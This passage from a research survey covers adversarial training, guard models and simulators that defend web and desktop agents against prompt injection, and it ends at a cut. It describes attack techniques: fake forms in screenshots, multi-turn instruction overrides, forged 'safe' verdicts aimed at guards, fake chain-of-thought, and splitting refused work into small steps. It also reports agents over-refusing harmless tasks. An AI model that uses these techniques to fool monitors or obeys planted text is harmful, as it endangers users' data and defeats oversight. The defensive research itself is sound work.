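Removing old attackers from ARLAS's training erased its gain on AgentDojo, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training against them is critical to resisting new attacks. But SPAG matched ARLAS on AgentDojo without using old attackers, so they can't be the only way to achieve that gain.

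Zhang and colleagues tested the idea separately in CoER. Their agent safely completed 51.7% of tasks under adaptive attack when neither side had trained against old opponents, 52.2% when only the agent had, as in ARLAS, and 54.1% when both had. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.5-point gain from ARLAS's version is too small to distinguish from chance.

Adding demonstrations after the adversarial training produced a much larger gain. Zhang and colleagues ran their trained attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and trained their own agent to imitate only the runs in which the model resisted the attack and finished the task. Adversarial training had cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%, and the demonstrations cut it to 0.2%. Safe completion rose from 54.8% to 76.2%.

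The demonstrations account for only part of the agent's resistance. In a separate comparison with matched amounts of data, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on demonstrations made under fixed attacks, without prior adversarial training. The adaptive attacker succeeded against it in 15.0% of cases. Using demonstrations made under the trained attackers instead reduced this to 6.0%, and also starting from the adversarially trained agent reduced it to 0.3%. A learning attacker seems to be useful partly because stronger models' responses to its attacks can serve as demonstrations. These agents worked through text tools, so the result may not hold for agents that use a screen.

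### DMAST: attacks the agent can read and see

ARLAS changes only text, so it can't prepare an agent for a fake dialog box in a screenshot. Liu and colleagues had found that attacks that altered screenshots extracted private data more often than attacks that altered text, and they built a training method called DMAST to cover both. Its attacker writes web code and chooses the code's position and appearance on the page. The browser adds the code to the live page, then produces the screenshot and the accessibility tree from the modified page. A fake form therefore appears in both, with a matching label and button. The software removes the added code before the next turn.

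One model, Gemma 3 12B, plays both the agent and the attacker, with a different prompt for each role. This halves the memory required, and Liu and colleagues expect the model to become better at recognising attacks as it learns to write them. Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The larger Gemma 3 27B plays both roles, and the smaller model learns from its successes. The examples include pages without attacks, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious.
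2. **Guided reasoning.** The larger model completes tasks on clean pages, and an attack is then added to each page. A helper model sees both versions and writes out the reasoning for the original action, without mentioning the attack. The small model learns to produce this reasoning and action when it sees only the attacked page.
3. **Self-play.** The agent and attacker compete and learn by GRPO, with the same rewards as in ARLAS.

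The second stage resembles Wallace and colleagues' context ignorance, extended from the final answer to the reasoning. Liu and colleagues want the agent to stay focused on the task instead of debating with the attacker. However, an agent that resists attacks without ever mentioning them doesn't warn the user, or a monitor that reads its reasoning, that a site is hostile.

### What DMAST achieved

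Liu and colleagues trained on MiniWoB++ and kept 28 of its tasks for testing. They also tested the agent on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which has more complex websites and was not used in training. The untrained Gemma 3 27B acted as the attacker in both tests. A completed task counts only if the agent revealed no private data.

| Training or defence | MiniWoB++: data leaked | MiniWoB++: task completed | VisualWebArena: data leaked | VisualWebArena: task completed |
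|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Security prompt only | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| SPAG | 14.4% | 22.7% | 35.1% | 6.2% |
| Automated red-teaming | 14.6% | 21.8% | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| DMAST | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST and security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

On VisualWebArena, DMAST cut the attacker's success rate from 41.2% to 21.4%. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The share of tasks completed rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, but that difference is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

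The trained agent still revealed private data in about one run in five and failed to complete about nine tasks in ten. The share of runs with neither a leak nor a completed task rose from 52.6% to 68.4%, so in most cases where training prevented a leak, the agent did not finish the task. On MiniWoB++, which resembles the training tasks, the agent leaked less and completed clearly more tasks.

A security prompt alone prevented more leaks than DMAST on both sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that the prompt made the agent too cautious to act, because completion on VisualWebArena fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. But that is only about three tasks, and the prompt didn't reduce completion on MiniWoB++ at all. The better argument for DMAST is that it raised completion when combined with the prompt. On MiniWoB++, the agent with both completed 25.0% of the tasks and leaked data in 4.5% of runs, while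 the agent with only the prompt completed 15.3% of the tasks.

Self-play accounts for about three quarters of the safety gain on VisualWebArena, and imitation for the rest. The leak rate was 36.4% after imitation, 36.7% after guided reasoning and 21.4% after self-play. When Liu and colleagues skipped guided reasoning, the final agent leaked data in 11.2% of runs on MiniWoB++ instead of 10.8%, and completed 23.8% of tasks instead of 25.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that guided reasoning improved the final agent.

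The attacker also changed during self-play. Early attacks were mostly standard account verification forms. Later ones referred to the user's task, and some worked over several turns, first overriding the agent's instructions and then asking for the data. A fixed set of single-page examples would not have included these multi-turn attacks.

### The case for a separate guard

An alternative is to leave the agent unchanged and train a guard model, a second model that inspects each page for injections. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's reasoning is too closely tied to finishing the task for the agent to detect attacks reliably. A guard only has to detect injections, and it can also protect a commercial agent whose weights outsiders cannot train.

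Their guard reads the screenshot and the page's text while the agent chooses its next action. If the guard approves, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system asks the user, and ends the run if the user doesn't approve. The two versions of the guard took 2.2 and 3.2 seconds per page, while the agents took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds per action, so the guard added no delay.

A guard can be trained without working web pages because it judges one page at a time and doesn't need the results of actions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles and inserted unrelated instructions into about half of them. They trained the guard first on GPT-5's explanations of the correct verdicts, then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the required format and 0 otherwise. Without the explanations, GRPO had no effect on the larger version of the guard, because it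 didn't follow the format reliably and so earned no reward to learn from.

On the three VPI-Bench platforms with pop-up attacks, the larger guard cut the attack success rate against an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 17–37% to at most 1.7%. Against a Gemini browser agent, it cut the rate from 84–97% to zero. On harmless WebArena tasks, the guard's false alarms lowered the agents' success rates, particularly in the shop, where tasks take more steps. Letting the user confirm once that a page was safe recovered part of the loss.

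### WARD and a less favourable retest

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller guard on far more data. Its main training set has about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, such as email, messaging and social media. The researchers added attacks to the real pages as banners, pop-ups and similar elements, and to the simulated platforms in messages, comments and product descriptions, where strangers would normally write. About half the examples are harmless, and many of these contain a harmless message inserted where an attack would be, so the guard can't treat every added banner as hostile.

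A guard reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can try to mislead both. A second round of training covers text that instructs the guard to report the page as safe. A third round applies adversarial training to the guard instead of the agent. An attacker model uses a record of what worked before to rewrite its injections until one gets past the guard. Another model discards attacks that are unrealistic or no longer harmful. The guard then trains on the remaining successful attacks, and the cycle repeats.

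Cao and colleagues compared WARD with WebAgentGuard. Recall in the table is the share of attacked pages that a guard flags.

| Measured by Cao and colleagues | WebAgentGuard, 8B | WARD, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on WARD's test pages | 85.2% | 99.7% |
| Recall on VPI-Bench | 78.1% | 100% |
| Recall on *WASP* | 58.3% | 100% |
| Recall on WARD's test pages, with a forged verdict in the page code | 22.9% | 100% |
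| False alarms per step on harmless WebArena tasks | 13.1% | 0.25% |
| Drop in performance on those tasks | 7.9% | 0.25% |

WebAgentGuard did worse in the retest than in its own paper, which reported 87.6% recall on VPI-Bench. Chen and colleagues had also tried to mislead their guard with planted text, but its recall usually rose because the text looked suspicious. The forged verdicts in the retest imitated the guard's output format and were much more effective.

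False alarms accumulate over a task. If they were independent from step to step, a guard with a false alarm rate of 13.1% per step would interrupt about 75% of ten-step tasks, and one with a rate of 0.25% would interrupt about 2.5%. The measured losses were smaller for both guards, probably because alarms tend to recur on the same pages and the agent would have failed many of the tasks anyway.

WARD's perfect recall applies to attacks that already existed. When Cao and colleagues let their attacker try up to ten times per case on unfamiliar sites, the attacker got past the guard in about 3% to 6% of cases. Several of the same researchers also built VPI-Bench, WebAgentGuard and WARD, so the evidence comes from a small group.

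Guards have produced much lower attack success rates than DMAST, but the studies used different attacks and agents, so the results don't show which approach is better. The approaches also handle detected attacks differently. In Chen and colleagues' design, a correct alarm followed by the user's refusal ends the run, whereas ARLAS and DMAST reward the agent only for finishing the user's task on the hostile page.

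## Can a model generate the training environment itself?

ARLAS and DMAST trained agents in working web pages, so every training task needed a site that could run it. A world model removes that requirement. It predicts the next page or screen from the history and the agent's action, and the agent then acts on the prediction as if it were the real page. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a family of such models for the open web. Given the user's instruction I and the pages s and actions a so far, the model draws the next page from a probability distribution:

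sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

With a world model, a researcher can write a bank's transfer page as a few lines of text, plant a message in it, and let the agent obey the message without moving real money. The researcher doesn't have to program the bank's site or decide in advance which buttons will work.

The model's predictions can be wrong. A deleted file may reappear three pages later, or a click on a button that doesn't exist may produce a confirmation. Xiao and colleagues trained models on more than a million recorded interactions, mostly from real websites, and had a language model score how well each prediction matched the real next page. Their largest model averaged 71 out of 100, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) when prompted to do the same job. Mistakes also carry forward, because each predicted page becomes part of the history used to predict the next. If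 each page had an independent 5% chance of a serious error, 43% of runs with eleven predicted pages would contain at least one.

Xiao and colleagues also report that their model tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit whatever the agent has just done. An agent trained on these predicted pages may learn that careless actions work.

Even so, training on generated pages can improve an agent's performance on working software. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 runs generated with their world model. Its success rate rose from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena and from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++. Both benchmarks run real code, but the tests contained no attacks.

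### MirrorGuard: a simulator with a written record

MirrorGuard is a separate model that rewrites an agent's unsafe reasoning before the agent acts on it. To train it, Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of examples of unsafe reasoning paired with corrected versions. They built a text simulator to collect them, because using a real desktop would have meant letting agents delete files and open phishing links, then restoring the machine each time.

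The simulator uses a symbolic record to stay consistent. This record is a structured list of the open windows, the buttons and fields in each, and all the files and folders. At each step, the agent reads a description of the active window and chooses an action. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, works out the consequences and edits the record, where a file stays until an action deletes it. Ordinary code then turns the record into the next description, so the description can't include a button that the record lacks.

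The record helps prevent forgetting, but the language model still determines what each action does. If the model wrongly treats a malicious download as harmless, that mistake will stay in the record for the rest of the run.

Zhang and colleagues also used a model to generate the risky tasks. The model created users and goals for common applications and wrote safety rules for each scenario, such as a ban on downloading programs from untrusted sources. It then wrote a request designed to lead an agent to break a rule during ordinary-looking work. This produced 1,288 task outlines.

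After an agent attempted the tasks in the simulator, a model judge labeled each of the agent's thoughts safe or unsafe, and another model rewrote the unsafe ones. The rewritten thoughts are instructions to refuse illegal requests, ask before an irreversible operation, and inspect the evidence first, for example by checking where a link leads. The training set has 14,849 corrections and 9,534 unchanged safe thoughts, from which the corrector learns when not to intervene.

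The corrector is a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, although its safety training used only text. On a real computer, it receives the agent's thought thₜ, the screenshot oₜ and the history hₜ, and returns a corrected thought. The agent then chooses its action from the corrected version:

thₜ′ = R(thₜ, oₜ, hₜ),  aₜ′ ~ π(· | thₜ′)

Zhang and colleagues tested it with six agents on RiOSWorld and OS-Harm, both of which use real desktop software. The table shows the results for UI-TARS-1.5, an open agent from 2025. The false refusal rates come from 39 harmless OSWorld tasks.

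| Defence on UI-TARS-1.5 | Unsafe runs, RiOSWorld | Unsafe runs, OS-Harm | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 30.0% | – |
| GuardAgent, which blocks unsafe actions | 53.9% | 16.4% | 20.5% |
| A 72B model prompted to correct thoughts | 48.4% | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| MirrorGuard, 7B | 13.0% | 1.8% | 5.1% |

Across all six agents, MirrorGuard's false refusal rate averaged 5.13%, or 12 wrong refusals in 234 runs. GuardAgent's averaged 22.2%.

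These unsafe rates combine several kinds of risk, and planted instructions are only one of them. Zhang and colleagues left out RiOSWorld's two phishing categories because they couldn't test them fairly or reproducibly. The category most like prompt injection is misleading notices on the screen, where UI-TARS with MirrorGuard acted unsafely in 12% of runs.

Correcting a thought should let the agent finish the user's task, whereas a block would end the task. The main results don't test this, because they count unsafe runs and false refusals but not completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues avoided completion rates because the agents they tested solved few OSWorld tasks to begin with.

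An experiment without the simulator supports its design. Zhang and colleagues trained a second corrector on runs that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote directly from the task descriptions. Averaged over three risk categories, UI-TARS acted unsafely in 76.0% of runs with this corrector and in 20.4% with MirrorGuard. The difference was largest in image-editing tasks, at 90% against 8%. The experiment removed both the record and the step-by-step interaction, so it doesn't show how much the record contributed on its own.

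Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the corrector needs to see the screen. They trained a text-only model on the same data and gave it written descriptions of the screenshots. With this model as the corrector, UI-TARS acted unsafely in 26% of the on-screen notice tasks, compared with 12% with MirrorGuard. The descriptions probably left out details that revealed the deception.

An attacker can also write text aimed at the corrector. When Zhang and colleagues planted an assurance that the action was safe, the unsafe rate rose from 6.7% to 10.0% with MirrorGuard and from 33% to 63% with the prompted 72B corrector. They used a single fixed text, so they didn't test against an adaptive attacker.

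### A harder test with harmless requests

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) tested MirrorGuard on OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless but the surroundings or the outcome are dangerous. For example, the agent may have to log in to a site that turns out to be a phishing page, or forward a document that contains passwords. Each task was run three times and counted as unsafe if any run caused harm.

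They also tested defences on 50 hard tasks, drawn from those on which Claude Opus 4.5 had acted unsafely in all three runs. The table includes their results on VPI-Bench as well.

| Test | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | EvoCUA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard tasks, no defence | 96% | 100% |
| 50 hard tasks, MirrorGuard | 70% | 24% |
| All 300 tasks, no defence | 95% | 94% |
| All 300 tasks, MirrorGuard | 52.3% | 16.0% |
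| *VPI-Bench*, warning in the system prompt | 19.2% | 52.1% |
| *VPI-Bench*, MirrorGuard | 14.2% | 4.1% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that MirrorGuard offers only limited protection when the user's request is harmless. This is true of UI-TARS, which still caused harm on more than half of the tasks. MirrorGuard worked much better with EvoCUA, but partly by refusing too much. It refused 17 of 36 harmless OSWorld tasks (47%). The six agents in the original study, which did not include EvoCUA, all had false refusal rates of 7.7% or less, so how often the corrector causes false refusals may depend on how the agent writes its thoughts.

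The scoring rule explains part of the difference from the original results. If the three runs of each task were independent, a 52.3% chance of harm in at least one run would mean about a 22% chance per run, which is closer to the 13.0% on RiOSWorld. Runs of the same task are usually correlated, so the true rate per run is probably higher than 22%.

Much of OS-BLIND also falls outside prompt injection. Some tasks involve scams aimed at anyone who visits the page, and in others the agent does harm by mistake. VPI-Bench is a better measure of how well defenses work against planted instructions. On that benchmark, attack success rates were lower with MirrorGuard than with a warning for both agents. Ding and colleagues couldn't use MirrorGuard with Claude because it has to replace the agent's raw reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't let outsiders access.

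Another of their experiments suggests why harm is hard to catch when each step looks harmless. They took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but had carried out when another model divided up the work. Claude caused harm on 27.9% of them when given the user's original request again, and on 79.1% when given the same work as a list of small steps. A corrector that checks one thought at a time may likewise miss a danger that is apparent only from the whole task.

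### AdvSim2Real: a changing supply of tasks

MirrorGuard does not change the agent's weights, and its training data came from a fixed set of tasks. Hashmi and colleagues instead trained the agent itself and let both the tasks and the attacks change as it improved. Their system, AdvSim2Real, runs entirely inside the 14-billion-parameter version of WebWorld. They kept this world model's weights fixed so that every round of training used the same simulator.

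Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, learned the roles of task writer, attacker and agent. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each run. The agent received all pages as accessibility trees, without screenshots.

Training had two stages. In the first, the task writer produced a goal and a starting page, usually a form with the records needed to fill it in. The agent attempted each task six times. If the judge accepted a share p of those attempts, the task writer earned

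q(p) = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing near-duplicates. A task that the agent solves half the time earns q(0.5) = 1, and one that it solves 90% of the time earns q(0.9) = 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing.

The reward favours tasks of middling difficulty because, as in GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result. Six independent attempts all have the same result only about 3% of the time when the agent's chance of success is 50%, but about 53% of the time when it is 90%. The task writer did not reach the right difficulty immediately, and in the first recorded update of the agent, 178 of 300 groups still had identical results.

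### Rewarding only the attacks that change the result

In the second stage, Hashmi and colleagues froze the task writer and trained the agent and attacker in turn. The attacker read the task and its first page, then proposed one instruction and the step at which it should appear. It couldn't edit the page directly, so it sent a request to the world model, which included the instruction in its next prediction, usually as a notice in the page's own style.

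A small agent often fails without any help, and an attacker that earned credit for every failure would learn little about attacking. Hashmi and colleagues therefore rewarded only "success flips". They saved several clean runs of each task, replayed each one up to the chosen step, added the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker's reward was

R = (clean successes that fail once the injection appears) / (all clean successes),

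minus a penalty for proposing attacks that resembled each other.

Suppose the agent succeeds in four of six clean runs. When the researchers replay the runs with the injection, three of those four fail. One of the three failures doesn't count because the world model never displayed the injection, so the attacker scores 2/4 = 0.5. The two runs that failed without the injection don't affect the score.

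The agent then trained on a mix of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and clean tasks. It earned +1 for a run that the judge accepted and −1 for most failures, but 0 if it failed the task while avoiding a specific action that the attacker had named. An agent that failed the task could therefore score higher by avoiding the named action than by taking it. ARLAS's rewards don't make this distinction.

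### What the training achieved

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks not used in training. Each form had two fields the agent had to leave unchanged and two buttons it was not allowed to press. The attackers were the three saved during training and Kimi-K3, a frontier model that had not been used in training. An attacker could add one injection per run and choose when to add it.

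All the figures are completion rates according to the judge.

| Agent | Clean completion | Completion under learned attackers | Completion under Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After training on tasks | 79.33% | 54.34% | – |
| After training on tasks, then attacks | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |
| Trained on attacks without the first stage | 76.67% | 57.04% | – |

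The trained agent completed more tasks in every condition, so any resistance it gained didn't come from giving up ordinary work. But an agent that is better at filling in forms will also complete more of them under attack, even if injections divert it just as often. Two thirds of the improvement under the learned attackers came from the first stage, which contained no attacks. The second stage added 3.14 points, about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, which is weak evidence that training against the attacker helped.

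The ablation in the last row is better evidence that the second stage helps. Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage and started the attack training from the untrained model. This agent completed nearly as many tasks under attack as the full system, but fewer clean ones. Injections therefore lowered its task completion by about 20 points, compared with 24 for the full system and 27 for the untrained model. The second stage also includes clean practice, so this gain isn't due to the attacks alone.

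Kimi-K3's attacks were far stronger. Training raised the agent's completion rate under these attacks by 7.72 points, a relative gain of 33.6%, but it also raised the completion rate without attacks by 6.44 points. The attacks therefore lowered completion by almost as much after training (50.6 points) as before (51.9 points). Under attack, the trained agent kept 38% of its attack-free completion rate, compared with 31% for the untrained agent.

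Every figure comes from a single training run. Hashmi and colleagues repeated the tests three times, or twice for Kimi-K3. These repeats measure how much the same agent varies between attempts, but not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

### The browser test

Hashmi and colleagues checked whether the first stage had taught real skills by turning the 150 starting pages into web pages and opening them in Chromium, a real browser. A state check compared the submitted form with the correct answer and confirmed that the agent had left the protected fields and forbidden buttons alone.

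Strict success rose from 25.56% for the untrained agent to 44.44% after the first stage, and the share of correct fields rose from 52.5% to 73.2%. Much of the gain came from the agent learning to submit the form, as the share of runs in which it never did so fell from 16.2% to 2.0%. This is good evidence that practice in a world model made the agent better at operating working pages.

The browser test provides no evidence about resistance to prompt injection, because it contained no injections and the researchers didn't run the second-stage agents in it. They tested agents under attack only in the world model.

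The browser test also showed that scoring in the simulation had been lenient. About 46% of the runs that counted as successes in the world model failed the strict check in the browser for the agent trained on tasks, compared with 69% for the untrained agent. One type of task, finding the cheapest item that met several conditions, had no strict successes, although the judge had accepted between 40% and 58% of the simulated attempts.

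Part of the gap arose because the world model accepted malformed commands. When the untrained agent filled in a field, it often added a stray instruction to press Enter. The world model filled the field anyway, while the browser's interface rejected the command. But such errors alone explain few of the failures. The most common failure was submitting a wrong value, and the two tests also graded the runs differently.

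### Why the attack results are hard to interpret

The judge makes mistakes that affect training as well as scoring. In one training task, it accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the right answer was 21,042. In another, it accepted all six attempts although their totals were wrong. Hashmi and colleagues found these cases by inspection and don't know how common such errors are. The world model can also display a value the agent never entered, which would mislead even an accurate judge. The judge also reads the same planted text as the agent.

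The attacks may be milder than the attacker specified, because the world model learned from ordinary web pages and tends to soften or omit implausible requests. Each attacker had to specify a phrase that would identify its injection on the page. In the tests, the learned attackers' exact phrases appeared in fewer than 0.5% of runs, while Kimi-K3's appeared in 72% to 81%. Agents still did much worse in runs that contained a learned attacker's request, so those requests had some effect. But Kimi-K3's advantage may be due partly to its writing text that the world model was more likely to reproduce.

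The learned attackers also did not request an injection in many runs. In the runs where they did, completion rose from 41.8% for the untrained agent to 49.5% for the fully trained one.

Hashmi and colleagues also didn't measure whether the attacker got what it wanted. They report task completion under attack but no attack success rate, so an agent that ignored the planted instruction and then mistyped a number scores the same as one that pressed the forbidden button. They didn't check whether the task was still possible after the injection, either. In 13.4% of the cases where an attack turned a success into a failure, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. In some of these, the world model had responded to the injection by generating a notice that the form was blocked, and the agent reported this to the user, so the run counted as a failure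 even though the attack hadn't diverted the agent.

### Environments that a model writes as code

A model can also write the environment once, as a program that then determines what happens. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that call functions and have no screen. The study excludes browser agents and injections in web pages.

A language model reads an example task and infers what kind of system it belongs to, such as a hospital's patient records. It lists the data the system must hold, the rules it must enforce and the operations it must offer, then writes a Python program that implements them. A testing agent tries the operations with valid and invalid inputs, and a checking agent compares the results with the rules. The pipeline discards programs that fail too often. Each environment costs about $0.59 to produce, mostly for the testing.

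The system then finds an injection point by searching the program for text fields that one operation can change and another displays, such as the notes on a medical consultation. It runs the agent on the clean task to see which of these fields the agent reads, and plants the attacker's instruction in one of them. A model writes a state check for the user's task and another for the attacker's goal. Three students judged sample runs themselves and agreed with the checks more than 95% of the time.

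Mou and colleagues can therefore report an attack success rate, which AdvSim2Real lacks. On their 87 test tasks, the rate against GPT-5 (August 2025) ranged from 1.2% to 59.1%, depending on which of six standard wordings surrounded the planted instruction. Planted instructions worked better when the agent encountered them early in the task.

For training, they used 60 other environments. A small model first imitated successful clean runs, then practised under attack by reinforcement learning with the reward

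R = R_task − R_injected,

where the first term measures completion of the user's task and the second completion of the attacker's. Finishing the task safely earns 1, doing nothing earns 0, and serving only the attacker earns −1. An agent that finishes the task and also obeys the attacker earns 0, the same as one that does nothing.

The table compares this training with the same kind of training in clean environments, for Qwen3-8B.

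| Qwen3-8B | Attack success rate, ToolHazard's test | Attack success rate, AgentDojo | Completion under attack, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.1% | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Trained without attacks | 19.3% | 27.1% | 46.5% |
| Trained with attacks | 18.1% | 18.3% | 52.1% |

On ToolHazard's own test, nearly all the improvement came from training without attacks. Including attacks in training made a clear difference on AgentDojo, which other researchers had built by hand. The AgentDojo result is more useful because its environments and tasks were unlike those used in training.

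Mou and colleagues also trained a model on three of the six wordings and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 28.8% after training without any attacks, and to 26.9% after training with the three known wordings. They take the drop to 26.9% as evidence that resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but including attacks in training accounts for less than two points of it.

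As with generated websites, a hijacked agent can do only what the program allows. ToolHazard deals with this by having its attacker plan with the same operations the agent can use. Extending the method to computer-use agents would require the model to also write a working interface, with places where a stranger could plausibly leave a message.

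## What have AI companies reported from training at scale?

The academic studies of adversarial training used small open models and a few kinds of task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the agents they sell, with far more computing power and with access to reasoning that outsiders can't see. They also decide which test results to publish.

### The attacker behind the Atlas update

In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update for Atlas, the browser whose agent sent the resignation letter in the company's demonstration. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections, so the company retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

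OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to hijack its browser agent. This attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the victim agent as if it had encountered the text. The simulator returns a full record of the victim's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. It repeats this several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI argues that the record gives the attacker more to learn from than a pass or fail result. Outside attackers don't have this advantage, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

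OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its attacker partly because harmful goals such as a bank transfer take many steps, and whether an attack succeeded is clear only at the end. The trained attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still work. The records also show where to improve the monitors and the safety instructions in the agent's context. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can add that technique to the loop.

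OpenAI described how the loop works but published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. It also didn't disclose whether the simulator loads working web pages or has a model predict them. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. It still advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as handling all their email.

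### How GPT-Red learns to attack

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained on a much wider range of tasks.

Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red may change one tool response, such as the body of an email or the text of a search result, or a few ordinary files. It can't change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at the injection point. Its goals include getting the agent to send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

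OpenAI built most of these scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. A round of training works as follows:

1. The software selects a task, a defender model, an injection point and a goal for the attacker.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it.
3. Programs and language models check that the final attack stays within the limits. An invalid attack earns nothing.
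4. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward encourages it to refuse the injection without aborting the task, as in ARLAS. GPT-Red's training varied the defenders, whereas ARLAS varied the attackers. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine fixed defenders, an attack that beat one didn't always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

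In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against an attacker that also learned became more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers. The experiment used a smaller GPT-5 model and direct injections, which the attacker types to the model, so it is stronger evidence for the general method than for its use on web pages.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

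In some scenarios, the defender works from screenshots, and GPT-Red may alter one region of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. It must submit its attack as an image and has an image generator to make one. In related scenarios, GPT-Red replaces an image in a search result or document and must preserve the facts the user's task requires. AdvSim2Real had no such rule. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text.

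### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in mid-2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship version. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), contains the best-known results, and the paper adds some less favourable ones. OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

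| Test | Where the attack appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red and human testers against GPT-5.1, in a replica of a public red-teaming competition | Tool output | GPT-Red succeeds in 84% of scenarios, people in 13% |
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, in the same replica | Tool output | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | Messages to the model | 0.05% succeed |
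| Several indirect benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer tools and browsing | Over 97% accuracy |
| Attacks, datasets and domains excluded from GPT-5.6's training | Several kinds of tool and file | GPT-5.6 resists between just over 50% and 89% |

None of these results isolates agents that work from screenshots. The browsing benchmarks probably don't either, since the paper's browsing scenarios change a web page's text before a search tool passes it to the model.

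In the first two rows, the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, whereas the 4% is an average over individual attempts, so the two figures don't show a fall from one to the other.

GPT-Red's lead over the human testers also depends partly on being able to test its attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks beforehand. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

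The 0.05% failure rate has little bearing on computer-use agents because it concerns direct injection. In a typical test, the developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret and an attacker sends a message to try to extract it. The most striking improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These attacks' success against GPT-5.1 fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of a passage by its style.

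TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that in the tests in GPT-5.6's system card, its safety document, indirect injection through tools and outside content still succeeded more often than attacks through chat. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, gives Sol's scores from the card as 1.000 for connected services such as email and 0.910 for general function calling. The announcement's "over 97%" therefore applies to only some of the indirect tests.

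The last row of the table reports the most demanding test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all long coding tasks from training. Attacks still succeeded between 11% and nearly 50% of the time, depending on the test. These rates overstate the danger from a typical attack because the researchers selected for difficulty, but they show that the training did not protect the model against all of GPT-Red's attacks.

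OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and excessive refusals, to check whether it had become safer by doing less. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. The announcement includes no numbers from the refusal tests, so readers can't calculate a false refusal rate or see whether the tests included pages with harmless instructions that the agent should follow. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private because an outsider could use it to attack other systems.

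### From a simulated vending agent to the live one

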